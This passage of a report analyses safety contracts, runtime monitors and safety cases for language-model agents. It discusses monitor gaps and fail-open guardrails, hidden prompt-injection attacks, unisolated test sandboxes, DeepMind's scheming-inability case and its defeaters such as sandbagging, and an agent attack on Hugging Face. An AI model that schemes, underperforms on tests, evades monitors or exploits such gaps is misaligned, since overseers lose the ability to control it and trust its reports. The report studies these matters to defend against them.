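| Weights, including fine-tuning and quantisation | Hash of the model file | Provider's statement |
| Temperature and reasoning | The chain's own settings and logs | The chain's request logs, if the provider applies the settings as requested |
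| Classifiers around the model | The chain's own installation records | Provider's statement |

The chain could therefore ask the provider to promise in writing that nothing behind a pinned version will change without notice. Pinning still only postpones the question of refinement, because the provider will eventually retire the old version. The notice period has to be long enough for the chain to test the replacement with its own prompt and settings.

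## Checking contracts while the system runs

The pharmacy chain can test a replacement model before customers use it, but an assumption that held at launch may fail later. A *monitor*, a program that checks a system's events as they happen, could detect the failure or stop the action that depends on the assumption, but only if the failure shows up in the data the monitor receives.

### What a monitor can check

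| Assumption | Data available to the monitor | What the data can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The question is under 500 characters | The text | Whether the assumption holds |
| This account may order this medicine | The permission record | Whether it holds, if the record is right |
| The model reads the basket before it adds anything | The log of the model's requests to other programs, known as *tool calls* | Whether it holds, if the log is complete |
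| The customer writes in English | The text | Usually whether it holds, less reliably for short or mixed-language questions |
| The mix of harmful requests matches the provider's test | Counts of the requests that somebody has recognised as harmful | Some changes in the mix |
| The customer wants a safe answer | The text and the account's history | Very little |

Intent is in the last row because the careful parent and the poisoner can type the same words, and a monitor cannot distinguish them if its data are the same for both.

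The mix of requests is harder to classify because a change in it shows only across many questions. If the contract assumes that 45% of questions are in Polish, chance alone would rarely move the share in a sample of 1,000 by more than about three percentage points, so a share of 60% would be a clear warning. The mix of harmful requests is harder to measure because the guardrail misses some of them. The chain could have pharmacists read a random sample of all conversations to include those. But if 1 question in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about five harmful ones, too few to estimate what share of harmful requests are disguised.

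### Contracts over tool calls

ContrAgent, a monitor that Xiao and colleagues built for AI agents, handles assumptions that a program can check exactly. Its contracts consist of yes-or-no tests on the agent's interactions. Tests can cover whether the agent called a certain tool, whether a tool's result matches a pattern, whether the caller has a permission, or how many calls the agent has made. An assumption may use only tests whose outcome the environment determines, such as those on tool results and permissions. Words like "always", "until" and "eventually" combine the tests into requirements on a whole session, and software turns each requirement into a small state machine. The checking uses no language model, so the same record always gives the same verdict.

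Take the pharmacy assistant that can put medicines in a customer's basket. The contract could assume that the basket service reports a valid number of packs whenever the assistant asks. The guarantee could be that the assistant reads the basket before it adds paracetamol and never takes the total above two packs. ContrAgent has three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
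| IDLE | The assumption has failed for good | The basket service returns an error message instead of a number |
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not | The assistant tries to add a third pack |
| ACTIVE | Neither has failed for good | The assistant has read the basket and added one pack |

The verdict can be ACTIVE while the agent still has obligations to meet. If the guarantee also requires a confirmation after every order, the verdict stays ACTIVE while a confirmation is outstanding. If a confirmation is still missing when the session ends, the verdict changes to FAIL. A final verdict of ACTIVE means that both the assumption and the guarantee held.

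ContrAgent can run live, blocking any event that would turn a verdict into IDLE or FAIL, or it can replay a finished record. The two modes can give different results. For example, if the assistant tries to add a third pack in its second action and the basket service fails during its fifth, the live monitor blocks the second action. If the session ran unmonitored, a later replay ends with the verdict IDLE, because the assumption is false of the record as a whole. Abadi and Lamport closed this loophole by requiring a guarantee to hold one step longer than its assumption. The replay also computes a verdict at every step, so an auditor can avoid the loophole by looking for the first FAIL.

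### What ContrAgent caught and missed

Xiao and colleagues tested the live mode on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and health care, with 40 tasks in each. Some tasks were allowed under the written procedure and others were not. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
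| The procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model that judges every call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. An integrator could therefore keep this part of its safety argument when it changes models, as long as the tools stay the same. But the share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor can't make a weak model more capable.

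The contracts did less well on old records, catching about 75% of the violations in 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a rule. To check whether misread events were to blame, Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential test, but this raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the remaining misses to rules that the contracts did not cover, and such gaps can go unnoticed, as they can in a list of assumptions.

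Another test used attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other material that agents read through their tools. Across recorded runs of 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. It relied on the benchmark's reference solutions, which specify the legitimate recipients and targets for each task. A real integrator would have to supply that list. A version with contracts learned from the attacks reduced the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues scored it on those same attacks, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would stop new ones.

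In 82% of the attacks that got through, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only diverted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the text of its reply. The pharmacy's main hazard is also in the reply text. ContrAgent could stop a third pack of paracetamol from being added to a basket, but the model can show a customer a wrong dose without calling any tool.

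The number of violations also depends heavily on which rules the integrator counts. On a further set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but on each of those tasks it broke a rule at least once. Nearly all its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successes and no violations rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three fields. An integrator that reported only the total number of violations would hide the difference between minor breaches like this one and serious ones such as an unauthorised refund.

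ContrAgent treats each requirement as either kept or broken, whereas Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) uses probabilities. As Bensalem and colleagues summarise it, an agent satisfies a contract if the contract holds with probability at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, over windows of k steps. The probability for one window is not the probability for a whole session, just as the probability for one request is not the probability for a conversation. The framework includes a theorem that limits how far behaviour can drift, and it detected between 5.2 and 6.8 minor violations per session that systems without contracts missed. Part of that difference is to be expected, since a system without a contract has no list of minor violations to check.

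### Why the monitor needs a contract

A monitor is a component too, so its verdicts hold only under assumptions. Those for ContrAgent include the following:

- The software that runs the agent reports every event truthfully. Xiao and colleagues leave the defence of this channel outside their scope.
- Every tool call passes through the monitor before the tool runs.
- The contracts express the intended rules. In the experiments a language model helped to write them and people inspected the result.
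- For the defence against hidden attacks, a suspicious address or name keeps its original spelling. The monitor matches text, so it loses track of a value that the model has reworded.

The guarantee is also limited because ContrAgent can check a tool's result only after the tool has run. If a bank transfer returns a malformed receipt that breaks an assumption, for example, ContrAgent can withhold the receipt from the agent, but the transfer has already happened.

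The pharmacy chain could add a second monitor to check that the first one receives every event, but the second monitor would have assumptions of its own. The chain's engineers have to show that some assumption holds before the system runs to end this regress. For instance, they could protect the basket service with a password that only the monitor knows, so that any call bypassing the monitor would fail, even if nobody logged it.

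### Contracts in existing applications

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how programmers check language models inside larger programs. The study covers 40 popular open-source agents, including coding assistants, web-browsing agents and research tools, with 13.4 million lines of code in total. It found 496 *call sites*, places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Of the models' outputs, 48% could determine what the program did next or were run as code, and 73% of those never reached a person.

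Weng and colleagues sort the constraints at a call site by how strongly the program enforces them. A limit of two packs of paracetamol could take any of three forms:

| Level | At the pharmacy | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The system prompt tells the model never to add more than two packs | A mistake by the model, or a stranger's instruction in something it reads |
| Code-checked | The program counts the packs and rejects the third | A bug in the check |
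| Capability-bound | The model has no tool that can add paracetamol | Nothing, as long as the model really has no other way to add it |

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues needed an independent idea of what each call site ought to check. They used four language-model agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol, and controlled what each could read:

1. One agent read the code and described what the call site was for, without mentioning how the program did it.
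2. Another received only this description and derived the *expected contract*, the constraints that the task needs. It had to justify each with an example of a failure that could happen without it.
3. A third read only the code and listed the constraints that the program enforced, the *implemented contract*.
4. The last compared the two.

Three of the researchers reviewed the results, either in full or in samples, and made 17,428 separate judgments.

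In these programs, 82% of call sites had checks in the code both before and after the call, yet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints were unmet. Usually a check existed but covered only some values or some paths through the program. Only 5.3% of call sites satisfied their whole expected contract, but this mostly reflects the 63% rate of unmet constraints. If a call site needs four constraints and each has an independent 37% chance of being met, all four hold about 2% of the time.

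Constraints on how the program asks the model were the most weakly enforced. For 67% of them, the program asked the model to comply but never checked the reply. In 268 cases the constraint was about form, such as the maximum length of a list, and a few lines of code could have checked it. Where the expected contract called for a capability limit, only a quarter of the constraints had one.

Some checks existed but approved too much. STORM, a program that writes articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". A lower-case "no" counts as approval, and so does a refusal to answer. Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, has an optional safety check in which a model judges whether a tool call complies with a policy. The code allows the call if the reply is empty or garbled, or if the request fails. Later safeguards would have stopped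 the call after an error, but the code doesn't report the error to them.

*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a software layer that deliberately offers a similar choice. The layer checks the input and output of every model call, and when a check fails, it sends the error message back to the model and tries again. If the retries also fail, the programmer can choose to return a safe default or the model's raw, unchecked output. Raw output may be acceptable for a draft email. The pharmacy would want the default, perhaps "Please ask a pharmacist", because otherwise the least reliable answers would reach customers unchecked.

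The 63% figure depends on what a careful analyst thinks each call site needs, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that others might choose slightly different constraints. They also tested how much the gaps matter for security. Of 1,697 gaps, 290 were technically exploitable, and for 114 of those the missing constraint was relevant to the attack. The 114 came from 60 distinct weaknesses, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. Code fixes of 1 to 366 lines stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and completely removed 23 of the weaknesses.

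By this measure, about 93% of the gaps are not a security problem, but the test excluded gaps whose only effect is a failed run or a lower-quality result. A wrong dose in an otherwise normal answer would probably count as lower quality, so the pharmacy could not dismiss its own gaps based on this figure. The chain also could not assume that the 22 weaknesses that never triggered would stay that way. In 15 of them, the model or the service running it refused to produce the harmful value, and another model might produce it.

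### Test environments that were not isolated

Even an assumption that is easy to check may go unchecked. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that some of their evaluations had run in test environments that were assumed to be isolated but were connected to the internet.

The implicit contract in an evaluation of this kind is that the evaluation harms nobody, whatever the model does, as long as nothing inside the environment can reach the outside world. The model may be told to attack every machine it finds, because all of them were set up for the test. Once there is a connection to the outside, some of the machines may belong to strangers, and the guarantee no longer holds.

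The three levels of enforcement also apply here. Telling the model in the prompt that it is in a simulation is prompt-only enforcement, and if the statement is false it makes matters worse, because the model may treat a real server as simulated. A script that tries to contact an outside address before each run, and stops the run if it connects, is a check in code. Using a machine with no network connection is a capability limit.

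The script takes little effort to run, but it tests only the routes its author thought of. An environment might block websites but still let the model download software packages, which also gives it a route to the outside. A monitor on the model's tool calls would also need a way to tell which addresses are outside the environment, since an attack on a prop and an attack on a real server can differ only in the address. The laboratory therefore has to discharge the assumption at the network level, and do so again whenever the settings change.

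### Three layers for an agent that acts

Bensalem and colleagues organise checks by when the necessary information becomes available. They propose three layers, each with its own contract, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Their caregiver's robot, for example, has to visit residents in Rooms 12, 15 and 18:

| Layer | When it checks | Assumption | Guarantee | Example |
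|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | The caregiver is authorised to make the request | The plan follows the instruction and the rules | Reject a plan that enters a room during rest hours |
| Operational | Once the sensors have reported | The user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in conditions for which somebody has certified it | Skip Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and set a speed limit for a dark corridor |
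| Functional | Continuously, while the robot moves | The operational layer's guarantee | No collisions and no excessive force | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

Information also flows back. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports this to the operational layer, and the user layer may then need a new plan.

None of the layers is perfect, so Bensalem and colleagues calculate how probable it is that all three guarantees hold. Write p_U, p_O and p_F for the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Their simplest bound, B1, is

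P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

In an illustrative example, three layers succeed in 95%, 90% and 92% of runs, so they fail in 5%, 10% and 8%. In the worst case, no two layers fail in the same run, and 23% of runs contain a failure. The system is therefore safe in at least 77% of runs, however the failures are related.

The chain rule, which they label B4, gives an exact answer:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

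Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds in runs where the user guarantee held, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds in runs where both earlier ones did. With illustrative values of 94% and 96%, the product is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 85.7%. The conditional values are higher than 90% and 92% because the example assumes that the user layer removes some plans that would have caused problems later. The integrator has to measure whether it does so in practice.

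B4 fits contracts better because a provider's promise is also conditional on an assumption. But the provider of the functional layer would have measured its 96% on its own mix of plans and rooms, not on runs that passed the integrator's first two layers. B1 requires only each layer's overall failure rate, which the integrator can estimate from records of the finished system.

Either formula sets a demanding target for the pharmacy. To claim fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000 from B1 with three equally good layers, the pharmacy would have to show that each layer fails less than about once in 30,000 runs.

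### An error in one of the bounds

Bensalem and colleagues also give a bound, B2, that is meant to improve on B1 when layers sometimes fail together. It adds to B1 the probability that each pair of layers fails in the same run:

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2 + (sum of the three pairwise probabilities)

B2 is not a valid lower bound. Suppose the three layers always fail together, in 10% of runs. Each p is then 0.9, so B1 gives 0.7. Each of the three pairs fails together in 10% of runs, so B2 adds 0.3 and gives 1.0, although the system works in only 90% of runs.

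A run in which all three layers fail is counted three times in the separate failure rates and three times in the pairwise ones. B2 subtracts the pairwise rates from the separate ones, so the run cancels out and B2 is too high by exactly the probability that all three layers fail at once. The same error appears in Bensalem and colleagues' own example, where B2 gives 83.0% and their exact calculation from the same failure rates gives 82.6%. They warn that B2 can look reassuring while the real risk rises, but they still describe it as valid.

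A correct bound adds back the overlaps for only two of the three pairs. The failure total then includes all the user layer's failures, the operational failures that do not coincide with a user failure, and the functional failures that do not coincide with a user failure, so it counts every unsafe run at least once. In the example where all three fail together, the total is 10% + 0% + 0%, so the system is safe in at least 90% of runs, which is correct. With the robot's figures, where each pair fails together in 2% of runs, the total is 5% + 8% + 6%, so the bound is 81%.

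The two exact results, 82.6% and 85.7%, cannot both describe the same robot. If the operational guarantee holds in 94% of the runs that pass the user layer, those two layers must fail together in 4.3% of runs, not 2%. The figures are only illustrative, but an integrator with real measurements could use the same comparison to find mistakes in its data.

The error matters most when several layers rely on the same language model, because a single misunderstanding can defeat all of them. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer* takes a different shortcut by multiplying the success rates of groups of checks as if the groups were independent. When failures tend to coincide, this usually underestimates the overall success rate, which is the safer mistake. It overestimates the rate when one check's success makes another's failure more likely.

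### Does an agent need exactly three layers?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that three layers are the minimum for safe deployment. They offer a proof from three conditions:

1. The check on intent and policy must finish before the agent acts, using only information from before it observes the world.
2. A check on the agent's surroundings needs sensor data, which do not exist until then.
3. A check on movement needs the actual path, which does not exist until the robot is moving.

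The second and third conditions are hard to dispute. They rule out using a single check before the robot starts to approve everything it does afterward. For example, a filter on the instruction text can't predict that a resident will step into the corridor.

The first condition is not fully justified. Bensalem and colleagues defend it by pointing out that physical actions are often irreversible, which is a good reason to check the plan before the robot acts, but not before it reads its sensors. A robot could read its sensors while standing still, check the policy and the surroundings together, and only then move. The proof rules out this design on the ground that an unauthorised plan may already have started, but here the robot doesn't start any plan until after the checks.

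The proof also counts a single component as three layers with hidden boundaries if it performs the checks at the right times. Almost any working design then confirms the claim, because it either breaks a condition or counts as three layers. Bensalem and colleagues make a better argument for visible boundaries, that an assessor can measure each layer's failure rate separately. That makes separate layers useful to an integrator, especially one that buys them from different providers, but it doesn't make them necessary for safety.

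The number three also comes from the robot. The pharmacy's assistant has no arm or wheels, so a layer that controls force and speed would have nothing to do. It needs checks on the question, the answer and each change to the basket, with some of them repeated at every turn of the conversation. As with the robot, each check has to wait for the information it depends on, so the chain can't verify at login that the customer's fifth question will be in English.

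### Modules with named owners

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes reusable modules for AI agents' tools in which somebody is responsible for every assumption that no layer discharges. An integrator could instead list these assumptions, but nobody would have to act on the list.

A payments module, for instance, contains the program that issues payments, a description of everything this program can do to the records, and an account of how the records correspond to real money. Its developer proves guarantees, such as that the program records every payment instruction before sending it. These guarantees hold under stated conditions, such as limits on who else may change the records or use the payment credentials. Another integrator who meets the same conditions can reuse the proof along with the program. The spending limit is not part of the module, so one integrator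 can set it at £20 and another at £2,000 without a new proof about payments.

Each module also describes what may change while it is idle, which is the part an ordinary list of guarantees is most likely to omit. A shop may collect an earlier payment while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module has to allow for charges that arrive when nobody is using it. To join two modules, the integrator must show that running one changes the other only in ways the other's idle description permits. If the booking program can also cancel payments, the test fails, and the integrator must revise the descriptions or analyse the two modules together. The pharmacy's guardrail would benefit from a similar entry, because blocking a question about co-codamol changed the information the model had when the next question arrived.

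The integrator then works down from the claim about the whole system to the specific facts on which it rests, and identifies who can provide evidence for each. Before the agent starts work, the parties record every assumption that is still open, together with whoever undertakes to answer for it. For the pharmacy's basket and checkout, the record might look like this:

| Remaining assumption | Owner | Evidence |
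|---|---|---|
| The payment service never charges more than the instruction states | Payment company | Its contract and audit reports |
| No other program can change the basket | The chain's head of engineering | Access settings, checked every night |
| Two packs is a safe limit for one order | The chain's chief pharmacist | Clinical guidance, reviewed every year |
| The customer does not place a second order elsewhere | Nobody has accepted it | None |

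An assumption with a named owner can still be false. The payment company, for example, could sign for something it has never tested. But the empty last row shows before launch that the chain has to defend the two-pack limit without assuming that customers buy paracetamol only once, because no monitor on its own website can detect a purchase from another shop.

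## Reusing a model developer's safety case

An assumption has to be written down before it can have an owner, and for many assumptions about a base model, the model's developer would have to do the writing. Customers of frontier developers do not get component safety cases, so Barrett and colleagues tried to build another company's safety argument on the safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its own use of a model.

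### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The case comes from a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind. It deals with *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The argument allows that the model might have such goals and claims that it lacks the ability to do severe harm:

1. A scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, which means knowing facts about its own deployment and being able to use them.
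2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of stealth and on tests of situational awareness, so it lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm in DeepMind's internal deployment.

Safety researchers call this an *inability* argument. A *control* argument is that safeguards around the model prevent the harm, and an *alignment* argument is that the model has no harmful goals.

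The first step compares models with employees. According to the paper, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. If DeepMind watches its models at least as closely, and if models resemble people in the relevant ways, a model would need the same exceptional skill to succeed. The claim about the model's abilities therefore includes an assumption about how closely it is watched.

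In April 2026, a team that also included Barrett and Bloomfield published a critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the safety case's main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft of the critique.

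The reviewers could not tell what system the safety case was about. "AI model" might mean the language model alone, or also the software that runs it as an agent, with its memory, tools and guardrails. They drew a diagram of a realistic deployment with eleven components, and noted that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The other ten components can supply abilities the model lacks. If the prompt includes notes about the company's network, the model does not have to work out that information itself. If the agent software strings together steps that each look harmless, a monitor may not flag any of them.

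The environment was just as unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android and Search. The paper did not specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks, or who could stop it and how fast. It also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

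They also thought the test results were weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The model's failure on these tests is moderate evidence that it doesn't do this kind of thing, but only weak evidence that it would lack situational awareness in a real deployment.

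To show that severe harm does not require stealth, the reviewers pointed to two accidents. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike crash counts against the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. But because it was an accident, it is weaker evidence about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur needs.

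The reviewers also judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and found it unusually explicit about its weaknesses. Some of the gaps might be acceptable in a research paper, but they are not acceptable to a customer who wants to build on it.

### A robot maker tries to use the case

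Barrett and colleagues ran their trial with a fictional customer, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster and more cheaply. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy spent 12 weeks on the safety case, playing both the experts who write the safety argument and the managers who have to decide.

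They soon found that DeepMind's case did not fit:

| | DeepMind's case | What RobotCorp needed |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Inside Google | Inside a robot company |
| Oversight | DeepMind's own, assumed to be at least as good as its oversight of staff | Whatever RobotCorp sets up |
| Harm to rule out | "Severe" harm, which the reviewers took to start at $1 billion or 100 deaths | A loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
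| Period | Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors, for four months | Three months, with new checks after every change |

DeepMind's safety case assumes oversight that RobotCorp doesn't have. RobotCorp could in principle satisfy that assumption by building oversight as good as DeepMind's, if DeepMind described it. DeepMind's guarantee about harm is also too weak for RobotCorp, since it would still hold if a robot crushed one worker, and nothing RobotCorp builds can strengthen that guarantee.

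The case also had unresolved *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in a safety case. For example, a model might act faster than its overseers can respond, or deliberately do badly on the tests. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the supposed inability case was in effect a control case, because it worked only with DeepMind's controls in place.

### What the team changed

The team first narrowed the use from the whole company to the developers who write product code. It then widened the system covered by the safety argument to include the robots' physical protections, such as force or speed limits that no software can override, and the process for getting new code into a product. According to Barrett and colleagues, widening the system made a previously impossible safety case feasible.

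The most useful change was to the assumption, which RobotCorp had inherited, that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. The team replaced it with a detection rate, E, because it contained no measurable quantity. Testers would plant harmful changes in the code, and E would be the share that RobotCorp's checks caught before the code reached the product, without raising so many false alarms that developers could not work. The team also specified an opponent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes, but cannot alter the checking tools.

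Five controls would have to achieve this rate:

- Every change must match an approved requirement.
- Several automated tools with different blind spots check the code, on machines that the agent cannot write to.
- Another analysis looks at all the agent's changes together.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change, at first without seeing the agent's explanation of it.
- If anyone confirms scheming, RobotCorp suspends the agent and quarantines its recent code.

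Even quarantine does not cover code in robots that customers already own, so a confirmed case would also trigger an audit of shipped products and perhaps a recall.

The argument applies to a specific combination of the model version, the software that runs it, and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp has repeated the tests.

The team also noticed that a coding agent can write some of the evidence about itself, such as tests and descriptions of changes. Their draft gives this evidence no weight unless somebody confirms it independently. The pharmacy chain would need a similar rule if it asked the base model to write its own test questions.

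Finally, the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for building the controls and gathering the evidence. RobotCorp's head of product development would make this decision. The new question is sensible for a manager but much easier, and the team admits that it did not compare the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity.

The draft's numbers are also unfinished. The target is a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months. Half of that is allotted to human malice, a quarter to mistakes by the agent, and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. Scheming can cause harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's other systems, such as its finances, but the draft allots the entire 1 in 40,000 to the robots' code, leaving nothing for the other systems. The team had not yet divided the scheming share between the two,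 and it lists the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 as an open problem.

### How much the trial can establish

The trial was a role play in which nobody deployed an agent, planted a harmful change or measured E. Its main purpose was to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety case. The trial developed only the argument about scheming in detail, leaving misuse and honest mistakes to separate cases that were not written for the trial. It is not independent confirmation of the April review, since Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both.

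The trial shows that a safety case written for one company's internal use can be nearly useless to another. It provides weaker evidence for the proposed solution, because the team had no case written for customers and so couldn't test whether one would work better.

### What developers could publish

Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a component safety case with each model, as makers of safety-critical parts do in other industries. It would have three parts:

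- The developer would attach *safety application conditions*, as railway suppliers do.
- An analysis of failures and weaknesses would describe how the model goes wrong and how often, so that integrators do not have to discover this themselves.
- Evaluation results would show how capable an opponent the model could be, and would apply to a named configuration.

RobotCorp could have used the conditions to decide what oversight to build, the failure rates to work out how effective its controls had to be, and the evaluations to check whether the opponent it had imagined was strong enough.

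It is less clear what claim the developer of a very capable model could make. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for such models, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An alignment argument would suit customers because it would hold in any deployment, but the researchers know of no component case that uses one. A control argument depends on controls that the customer must build. For now, a developer could probably offer only narrower claims, such as an error rate on a particular kind of task.

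### Conditions for the pharmacy's base model

The pharmacy chain needs a claim of this narrower kind. Suppose the model's maker guarantees at most one dangerous dose in 2,000 answers, for each listed language, under the conditions below:

| Safety application condition | Can the chain discharge it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| The application uses the named model version, with reasoning on, the stated temperature and no fine-tuning | Partly | Its logs cover the settings; the maker, which runs the model, must confirm the rest |
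| After every edit to the system prompt, the model still passes the 500 questions supplied with it | Yes | Test records |
| The application adds no documents except the chain's approved leaflets | Yes | A check in the code |
| The question is in English or Polish | Mostly | A language detector with a measured error rate |
| The application has an entry for age, weight, kidney disease and other medicines before it asks the model for a dose | Yes | It does not send the question until the form is complete |
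| Those entries are true | Partly | Prescription records confirm some of them |
| Nobody makes more than three attempts a day at a blocked question | Partly | The application can count attempts per account, but not per person |
| The customer wants a safe answer | No | Nothing the chain records would show it |
| The chain reports every dangerous answer it finds to the maker within two days | Yes | A log of reports |

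The fifth and sixth conditions replace the original assumption that the question includes the facts that a dose depends on. The chain's engineers can enforce the fifth, which leaves a smaller assumption that customers remember those facts correctly and report them honestly. The maker could reduce that assumption further by testing the model with wrong entries and publishing a second, higher error rate for them.

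The developer should drop the condition about intent, because no one in the chain can discharge it, and instead publish a result from testers who deliberately seek a harmful answer within a limited number of attempts.

The guarantee alone does not support the chain's claim of fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000. The guardrail would also have to stop more than four-fifths of the dangerous doses the model produces. The maker's failure analysis matters because the guardrail's ability to do this depends on what those doses look like. If the model typically writes "40 tablets" instead of "4", a guardrail could catch most of them. But if it typically gives an ordinary adult dose to a customer who weighs 40 kilograms, a guardrail that reads only the text of the answer could miss nearly all of them.

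### What providers published in 2026

Developers do publish documents with their models. A *system card* describes a model's evaluations and risks, and a *model card* is usually a shorter description with instructions for use. Anthropic released a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) is the model card of a guardrail that anyone can download. An integrator could sort some of their statements like this:

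| Statement | Document | Use to an integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Use the guardrail strictly in the prescribed scoring mode, which gives yes-or-no answers based on a specified template | Granite Guardian | A checkable condition: a program can compare each request with the template |
| The guardrail may run with or without written reasoning | Granite Guardian | A checkable setting, but the integrator needs to know which setting each published result used |
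| It outperforms other open-source models of its kind on standard benchmarks | Granite Guardian | Vague: a ranking, with no miss rate for the integrator's own requests |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low" | Claude system card | Vague: no number, and no condition on who uses the model or how |
| Mythos 5.1 does much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the reported cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench | Claude system card | A result on named tests, useful for judging how strong an opponent the model could be |

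The condition about the template is close to what a safety application condition should be, because it is specific and the integrator controls whether it holds. However, none of these statements includes a condition on the users, the system prompt or the number of attempts, or an error rate for a defined kind of task, all of which the pharmacy chain needs.

The system card's rating would not help the chain even if it came with a number, because it concerns catastrophic harm. The model could cause a customer to be poisoned every week without changing the rating. RobotCorp had the same problem with DeepMind's claim, which covered only "severe harm". This is not exactly a fault in the card, which Anthropic wrote to cover the largest risks, but a business with smaller risks needs a different document.

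Ratings can also depend on one another. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as a very low alignment risk, and reports no new concerning alignment properties. In the September card, the company changed its assessment from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An integrator that used Opus 5 would have to find out whether its model's rating had changed too. If the July rating had been part of a component safety case, the integrator could have looked up which of its own claims relied on that rating.

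### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known advocate of the view that safety is a property of whole systems. On this view, accidents often happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components interact in ways nobody planned for. A safety case for a model would then be mistaken in principle, since a model is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it for something.

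Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent. Analysts list the actions by which one part of the system controls another and ask when each would be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains how to build a safety case from the answers, so that its claims can be traced to the hazards, unsafe actions and loss scenarios the analysis found.

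This method might have caught the pharmacy's hidden overdose. Blocking a question is a control action, so an analyst would have had to ask when blocking is unsafe. The analyst could well have thought of the customer on co-codamol, whose first question never reached the model. The analysis still depends on the analysts' description of the system, which can be as incomplete as a list of assumptions.

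Barrett and colleagues accept the objection's premise. They write that the model is one component of a system of people and technology "whose safety is a system property", and they want developers' documents to fit into arguments about that system. Feakins and colleagues, who criticize separate cases for parts of a model's development, also note that safety cases can include analyses of both the system and its components. The objection defeats the claim that a model is safe, but not the claim that it gives a dangerous dose at most once in 2,000 answers under nine stated conditions. An analyst who uses STPA also needs to know how the model tends to fail, and its developer is usually best placed to find out.

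### Uses nobody foresaw, and who pays for the tests

Unlike a fuse, which has only a few uses, a language model is used in different ways by millions of customers, and its developer cannot write conditions for every use. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that some behaviours appear only in tests that resemble real use. A developer could therefore publish careful conditions and still omit the one that matters to a pharmacy.

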